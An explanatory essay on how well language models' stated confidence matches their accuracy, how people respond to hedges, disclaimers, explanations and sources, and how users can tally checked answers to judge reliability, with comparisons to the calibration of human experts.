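Most tests have found that models are too confident on average, but that they are often somewhat less confident when they are wrong than when they are right. The size of this difference varies greatly between models and tasks.

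Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used an algorithm to write yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The five models they tested overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). People who answered a sample of the questions got 66% right and thought they had got 70%.

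The models' confidence was still related to their accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, a drop of 10 points in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. The best models were right about 80% to 86% of the time when they claimed to be certain, so on these figures an answer from GPT-4o or o1 with 90% confidence was right only about 55% to 60% of the time.

Models' confidence doesn't fall enough when questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found average confidence of 88% but accuracy of 79%. In one test, models had to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models then stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the real probabilities from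 American life tables.

When a guess had to be within 1 year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the real probability was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81% and the real probability was 92%. Their confidence rose when the margin was wider, but not enough, so they were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people. Models trained to reason before answering did better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real probability, against 0.48 for the others.

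Models can also greatly overestimate how well they did on a task they have just finished. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on five tasks over about two years. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*), Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It identified fewer than 1 on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. The human participants' estimates became more accurate after they had done the task.

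Not every model was overconfident, though. On 22 difficult trivia questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted it would get about 14 right and got about 16. Its confidence was also the best guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.65. The three other models ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, and the human participants scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. On this task, a person's confidence was therefore a worse guide to accuracy than the confidence of most of the models.

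Cash suggests asking a chatbot how sure it is when the question is important, and treating low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. GPT-4o's nursing answers fit this advice, since 4 of the 5 it gave with low confidence were wrong. High confidence is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every tested model's stated confidence was above 80% whether its answers were right or wrong. The models' internal probabilities were again a better guide, but chatbot users don't normally see them.

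### Results for models released in 2026

Better models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact calculation. Others asked for facts a model would have almost no way of knowing, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

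Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both about 0.10. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question did about as well. But five of the models scored worse than the random guesser, and the worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest. Models like these are more accurate than random guessing, but they score worse because they don't express their uncertainty as the guesser does.

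Some later models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions using supplied evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a bleaker result. Six leading models judged the age of an answer's author, and for five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the judgment was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had produced it. This was a single, unusual task, but the result is a reason not to assume that confidence that is useful on one kind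 of question will be useful on another.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied confidence on unanswered questions. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance of success for each. They later set aside 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly stated.

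On the other 87 problems, the model's stated chances of success averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found 9, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer checked. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

Even so, the model's AUROC was 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems the model rated most likely to be solved, while expecting most of those attempts to fail. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only 9 successes and some of the problems were closely related. But the model was capable enough to settle 9 open conjectures and still badly misjudged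 how many it could settle.

### Training models to state their confidence

Reinforcement learning may contribute to overconfidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after this kind of training. Mehul Damani and colleagues, whom it cites, have tried to prevent this by grading a model's stated confidence along with its answer. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

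Under this rule, a fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model gives q as its confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q². The model can't increase this reward by exaggerating its confidence, but it can by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

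Terven and colleagues had less success with a related approach. They trained Qwen3-14B to choose between answering and abstaining, using a reward equivalent to the confidence-target rule. They tried several variations of the training, running each three times, but none gave a consistent improvement. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the method.

Training a separate selector to decide which answers to release, without changing the model, worked better. Averaged over two targets, the original filter released answers to 20% of the trivia questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers makes it possible to release more answers with a lower error rate.

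On a second set of questions, though, the selector scored slightly worse than a system that always abstained. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it on trivia, and its confidence estimates did not transfer well enough. Some of the apparent errors also came from the automatic grading, which rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference. A partial manual review barely changed the trivia result and did not establish that the selector beat constant abstention on the second set.

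### Whether hedges help readers

Hedges are useful only if people respond to them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether people do, in a September 2023 study of 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four were right and four were wrong.

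One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For another, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one like "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
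| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% (matching answers) | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy, while the impersonal ones had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Some participants said they opened the links or ran their own search because of a hedge. But hedges did not eliminate overreliance, and when the AI was wrong, people who saw its hedged answers still did much worse than people who had no AI.

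Randomly placed hedges probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so nearly any extra caution was useful. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for a better AI, random hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a highly accurate model needs to place its hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

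The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot might therefore prefer confident answers, although people can also turn against an overconfident human adviser once they discover the errors.

General disclaimers seem to have less effect. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a conversation in which a fictional chatbot gave advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of objectivity, but by less than the minimum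 the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

More than half the participants failed a memory check on what they had read about the data sources. Leaving those people out didn't change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the German researchers measured opinions about the chatbot, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether people got the answers right. The sunscreen information was also correct, so the disclaimer couldn't have helped anyone avoid an error.

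Showing people a confidence figure can backfire. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with badly calibrated models when they let people revise their answers to reasoning questions after seeing a model's answer. Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate but increased their overconfidence by 4.2 percentage points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their accuracy did not improve significantly further, but their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points.

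People became more confident after seeing answers that the models gave with 80% to 90% confidence, but those answers did not make them more accurate. Participants seem to have found the figures reassuring, although the models' record at that level of confidence was a reason to double-check the answers.

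## How users judge an answer and adjust their trust

Most chatbot answers come with no confidence figure, so readers judge them by other signs, such as how long and detailed the explanation is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, measured how well people do this. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave them sets of 40 exam-style questions, from high-school to professional level. Participants saw a language model's answer and explanation for each question and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

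People overestimated how reliable the answers were. Their estimates also matched the model's accuracy less closely than its internal confidence did, which Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. They call the second difference the discrimination gap: people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. The model's internal probabilities therefore contained signs of uncertainty that its explanations did not convey.

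According to UC Irvine (2025), participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

In another experiment, the researchers matched the model's wording to its internal confidence. Answers began with "I am not sure" when confidence was low, "I am somewhat sure" when it was medium and "I am sure" when it was high. People's estimates followed the wording, and both gaps narrowed for all three models in the experiment. The estimates were still generally less well calibrated than the internal probabilities. This wording made people more cautious about the answers that were more likely to be wrong, unlike the hedges that Kim, Liao and colleagues placed at random.

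### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for other features of an answer that affect whether people accept it. They first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants took contradictions in an explanation as a warning and looked for sources that could confirm the details.

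The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people and a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared its answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine based on language models. Each answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources also made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and made them less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

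Explanations mostly made people trust answers more, while sources and contradictions helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One possible reason is that a link makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

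These cues have limits. An answer can be wrong without contradicting itself, and the invented 27% was consistent with the rest of Claude's summary. A source can also be real but not support the claim, which is the error Illingworth now sees most often. Careful reading is also tiring. In one study, people who evaluated AI answers over several rounds relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and they missed well-written errors.

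### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes whether people decline to answer a question when they don't know the answer. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

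The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Deferring to it therefore could not be sensible delegation to a reliable source, although the participants had no way of knowing it was unreliable.

In Study 1a, some of the 314 participants could send each question to the model and see its reply. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so for Study 1b, with 310 new participants, the researchers saved three wrong replies to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice. Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The researchers reminded them of these payoffs at every question in Study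 3, and displayed the AI's advice automatically in Study 4.

| Study | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
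| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all the questions, so the remaining answers were wrong. In Study 3 without pay, people who had no AI got 40% of the questions wrong, and people with AI got 87% wrong. Since people with AI got fewer questions right overall, the advice must have led some of them to give up answers they knew or could have worked out.

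Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without pay, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with AI, even though the people with AI were less accurate. With pay, the averages were 38 and 74.

The payment rule is the same as a confidence target of 0.5, so someone who is 74% sure should answer. On average, people's willingness to answer made sense given how sure they felt, but they were overconfident. At the rates in Study 3, people who were paid for accuracy would lose about 50 cents per 100 questions without AI and about $6 with it.

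Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. When paid, people with AI also gave more right answers, and in Studies 3 and 4 they declined to answer more often, though still far less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on willingness to decline, but none of the three studies found this. The sums were small, and larger ones might have changed behaviour more.

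These experiments measure how readily people defer to a source that happens to be wrong, not how accurate people are with a leading model. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. If participants had deferred just as readily to a model that was right on five of the six questions, they would have done much better than people working alone. It is still unknown whether access to a source that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

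Participants never learned which model they were using, and they had no record of how well it answered questions about films. Many had probably used chatbots for ordinary questions and found them helpful. If so, deferring was a reasonable habit, but it failed on the kind of question used in the study.

Marcoccia and colleagues compare their findings with experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave varied an AI's accuracy without telling participants. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors, and neither pay nor time pressure eliminated the effect. They did not measure whether people declined to answer, so their experiments show that people defer to the AI, but not whether they do so instead of saying "I don't know".

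### Why doubt may not lead to a check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false answers. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most of the experiments measured only reliance, so it is often unclear whether people who relied on a false answer never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

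In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did on screen while using a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. People who let more of the errors into their final work tended to skip reading the task carefully at the start, copy whole sections of text and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but accepted it anyway. These are correlations, and a person in a hurry might both copy more and check less.

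This distinction also helps explain why general warnings do so little. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better. They helped people find errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task.

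Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar ran an experiment that compared a warning with an actual check. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 people each asked a question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

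Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply. Some of these people could ignore the button, and nearly half of them pressed it. The rest had to press it before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. People who were already doubtful would be more likely to choose to press it, which may explain part of that difference.

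Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also studied the effect of a chatbot's manner. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with answers from a chatbot, three right and three wrong. Half the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were roughly twice as high with the warm chatbot.

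However, the effect on right answers was almost as large, though it fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people more likely to agree with whatever they read. Warmth also had no significant effect on how often people found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, found that politeness made people less likely to fall for false answers on a difficult quiz.

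### Who checks, and who rejects right answers

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could use any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 never did. People were no more likely to visit such a site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were much less likely to visit one if they highly trusted chatbots, and somewhat more likely if they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot.

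People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out because the chatbot was right half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, the more trusting people would probably have been more accurate overall.

Doubting particular answers did not work much better. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected its answer. This helped when the answer was wrong, but they also rejected many right answers, and their accuracy across all the questions was slightly lower. Rejecting right answers, or underreliance, would do more harm with a better model, because more of the rejected answers would be right.

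Opening more web pages did not predict higher accuracy either, although consulting other AI tools did. This is only weak evidence against web search, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) challenges the idea that people check a source because they don't trust it. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them students, 67% said they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, but only 37% said they generally trust its answers. Trusting and checking had almost no correlation (0.01). Pyae concludes that frequent users can trust a chatbot and still check its answers as a routine, like proofreading.

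This seems to conflict with the browser records, in which trust strongly predicted checking. The records are better evidence of what people do, because Pyae asked about behaviour with a single question and people may overstate how careful they are. When Pyae removed five participants who gave the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, still small but in the expected direction. Even so, checking by routine has an advantage over checking on suspicion, because it can also catch errors that don't look odd, such as the 27% in Claude's summary.

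People's stated trust may also differ from how they act. In a second experiment by the German researchers who tested a disclaimer about sunscreen, 1,059 people rated a scientist as more trustworthy than a chatbot and the scientist's information as more credible. Such ratings suggest caution towards AI, but the people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments deferred to it on almost every question.

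### How errors change trust over time

Users who notice an error can lose more trust than the error warrants. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail, even when it does better than the human alternative. In a 2023 experiment by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues, people bet on an AI's answers. Even a few confident errors damaged their trust, which then recovered very slowly.

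Trust also depends on the kind of error. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) cites earlier research in which trust fell more when a machine failed at a task that looked easy. This reaction is often sensible with people, but less so with language models. Someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do hard ones, whereas DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a poor guide to how well it can explain a contract.

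In an online experiment with customer-service chatbots, hallucinations made people less satisfied, but the effect was smaller when the chatbot seemed more human. Seeming human may therefore limit customers' dissatisfaction after an error, which is good for the company running the chatbot, but it doesn't help customers decide whether to believe the next answer.

Users can work out how much a single error should matter with the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record, then takes the resulting share of errors as the estimated error rate. This keeps a short record from producing an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

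Suppose a user has checked two answers and both were right. The estimated error rate is 1 in 4, or 25%, and it rises to 2 in 5, or 40%, if the next answer is wrong. For a user who has checked 50 answers and found no errors, the estimate starts at 1 in 52, or about 2%, and one error raises it to 2 in 53, or about 4%. The estimate has doubled, but the source is still right about 96% of the time, so it would be a mistake to stop using it.

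A confident error should still count for more than a hedged one when users decide how far to trust confident answers. If one of the 30 claims Ben flagged as doubtful turns out to be false, his listener learns little about the 70 he didn't flag. Ann flags none of her claims, so each of her errors counts against everything she says.

Rare errors create the opposite problem. If 1% of a model's answers are wrong, a user who checks 50 answers has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. Checking starts to seem pointless, and the user is likely to have stopped by the time an error appears. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. People whose system had constant reliability missed many more of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. Later research found that holding people accountable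 for accuracy reduces this kind of complacency, which fits with the effect of pay on the film questions.

Many users don't check answers at all, so they notice only obvious errors. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers are wrong, but only one of the five looks odd enough to notice. These users will think the error rate is about 1%. If a new model makes the same number of errors but words them more plausibly, they may notice none and conclude that it has improved. Their trust therefore depends largely on how plausible the answers sound.

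### Keeping a tally of checked answers

Users can better judge how much to trust a model by keeping a tally of the answers they have checked, separated by type of question. A single error rate for a chatbot would mean little, because it depends so much on what people ask. This is one reason it is hard to treat a chatbot like a familiar source. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe other sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

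Each entry in the tally should record the model and version, the type of question, whether the answer expressed doubt, and whether it was right. The types should be broad enough to collect enough entries but narrow enough that questions within each type have similar error rates, such as "quotations from documents I supplied" or "dates and names from memory". Users also need to decide whether an entry is a whole answer or a single claim, since a long answer is more likely to contain at least one error.

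Users should choose which answers to check before reading them, for instance every fifth one. Someone who checks only suspicious answers will probably overestimate the overall error rate, and will learn nothing about errors that look normal. Users should still check suspicious answers, but list them separately.

A run of correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is e, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is

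(1 − e)ⁿ

The usual 95% bound is the error rate e at which the chance of finding no errors in n checks, (1 − e)ⁿ, is exactly 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean run less likely. Solving for e gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Answers checked | 95% bound with no errors | 95% bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
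| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

After 30 checks and no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. This upper bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record, and the true rate may be much lower. A user would need 300 checks without an error to bring the bound down to about 1%.

The bound also assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch only half, 30 clean checks are compatible with a true error rate of about 19%. Asking the same model whether it is sure may catch very few errors, in which case the tally would look reassuring whatever the error rate was. Thirty questions about a single document also provide less evidence than thirty about different documents, because one misreading could affect many answers or none.

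An overall error rate can hide a serious weakness on one type of question. Suppose a user asks 270 questions about programming, on which the model is wrong 0.5% of the time, and 30 about legal citations, on which it is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is about 2.5%, which is five times the rate for programming but only one-eighth the rate for citations. If the user starts asking mainly about citations, the 2.5% figure will no longer apply.

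This is why the count starts again with each new type of question. No one could have predicted from three hundred correct answers about programming that a model would invent the colour of a turtle. The count also starts again when the way the model works changes, such as when a user turns off web search, since a model that can look up a date and one that must recall it may have very different error rates.

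Users also have to restart their tally when the model is updated, even if its maker describes the new version as more accurate. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, so a user who had tested its predecessor on that task would have trusted it too much. Newer models can also do better. When Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots got wrong, they started with past failures and found that current models could answer most of them. An old tally still helps users decide what to check first, but its entries can't count towards the new version's bound unless there is good reason to think that the error rate has not changed.

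These restarts make it hard for one person to show that a model is very reliable. Someone who checks one answer of a given type each working day will have 30 checks after six weeks but will need more than a year to reach 300. By then the model will probably have changed. A team that uses the same version for similar work could pool its checks and reach 300 much sooner.

It takes far fewer checks to discover that a model is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. If it gets 20% of a certain type of question wrong, ten checks have an 89% chance of turning up at least one error. Ten checks are therefore a sensible start with any new version or type of question, but finding no errors doesn't mean the model is safe to trust without checking. A model with a 25% error rate would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

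## What experience with unreliable human experts shows

Most patients can't keep track of their doctor's mistakes, because telling a wrong diagnosis from a right one takes medical training. They rely on doctors anyway, and philosophers have tried to work out when that is reasonable.

### Relying on reasoning one cannot assess

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with a list of things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Life is too short to gather the evidence for all of them, and for some he might never manage it. He believes that relativity is correct, for example, but after failing to master first-year calculus he doubts he could ever follow the proof.

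Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert does. Learning that a cardiologist trained for years and studied the scan teaches a patient nothing about hearts, but it gives them a reason to believe the cardiologist. That belief can be rational even if the patient couldn't do the cardiologist's work, judge it or understand it. Hardwig thinks that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, even a patient whose doctors disagree should not make their own diagnosis after a little reading.

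The one condition is that the chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. When Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, there was apparently no such person.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig leaves open how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to decide.

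One source of evidence is the arguments the experts offer. A layperson usually can't judge the technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman doesn't trust quick, smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

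Agreement among experts adds evidence beyond a single opinion only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose a doctor correctly identifies 80% of cancerous moles and 80% of harmless ones, and a patient starts out thinking that their mole is equally likely to be either. The doctor is four times as likely to call the mole cancerous if it is than if it isn't (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so after hearing that diagnosis the patient should be 80% sure the mole is cancerous. If an equally accurate second doctor examines the mole independently and agrees, the ratio rises to 4 × 4 = 16, and the patient should be about 94% sure (16/17).

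In general, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first is right) ÷ P(second agrees | first is wrong)

If the second doctor endorses whatever the first one says, he will agree whether the first is right or wrong, so the patient should still be only 80% sure. The same is true of a colleague who agrees 40% of the time regardless of whether the first doctor is right. Likewise, a guru's thousand followers who believe whatever he says add no evidence to his own opinion. A second expert can add evidence without starting from scratch, by listening to the first expert's reasons and looking for objections that would have exposed a mistake.

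Laypeople can also judge an expert by other people's appraisals, such as degrees, licences and ratings. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned what the examiners believe.

Interests and biases are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, and it makes agreement within that field weaker evidence.

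Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Laypeople can often judge that record without understanding the subject, because many expert claims become easy to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether the car starts after the repair. But the record can be hard to find. Jurors, for instance, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

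### How often human experts are confidently wrong

Weather forecasters have some of the best records of any experts. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed American forecasting programmes and found that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981). They overestimated how likely it was that the outpatients they were treating had pneumonia.

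The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes figures for weather forecasters and doctors from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. When doctors put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, only about 15% of the patients had it.

Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and find out the next day whether they were right, whereas doctors may never learn what became of a patient. The doctors' estimates may also have been higher because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Although the doctors were poorly calibrated, they had some ability to tell patients with pneumonia from those without it. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that they responded correctly to differences in how much each symptom revealed.

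Doctors are not always overconfident. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a 2026 survey of 206 anaesthesiology residents, found that they got 81% of 13 items right but felt confident about only 64%. Their confident answers were right 91% of the time and their other answers 63% of the time, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.7. Half of the residents were still confident in at least one wrong answer.

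Doctors' confidence, like that of language models, tends to fall too little on hard cases. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) used seven cases. On the case that most people got right, accuracy was 70% and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the one that most people got wrong, accuracy was 35% but average confidence was 6.3.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found similar problems in politics. Over about twenty years, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly so happened, and about 25% of the ones they considered certain did not. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, and specialists were hardly better on their own subject than on others.

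Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments in which a small group, the "superforecasters", did far better. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites them, along with bridge players and weather forecasters, as proof that people can be well calibrated, and says that training improves calibration. Many respected professionals have had neither that training nor the feedback that forecasters get.

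### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

A scientist who is brilliant in one field can still make confident errors in another. Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the chemical bond, and helped show that sickle-cell anaemia comes from abnormal haemoglobin. In 1970 he published a popular book that recommended large daily doses of vitamin C to prevent colds, and he later claimed that the vitamin greatly prolonged the lives of people with advanced cancer.

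In 2013, Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker reviewed the trials on colds. Across 29 comparisons with more than 11,000 people, taking vitamin C every day did not make colds noticeably less common in the general population, so Pauling was wrong about the main claim. He was partly right, because daily vitamin C did shorten colds, by about 8% in adults and 14% in children, and it roughly halved the risk of catching one for people under heavy physical stress, such as marathon runners.

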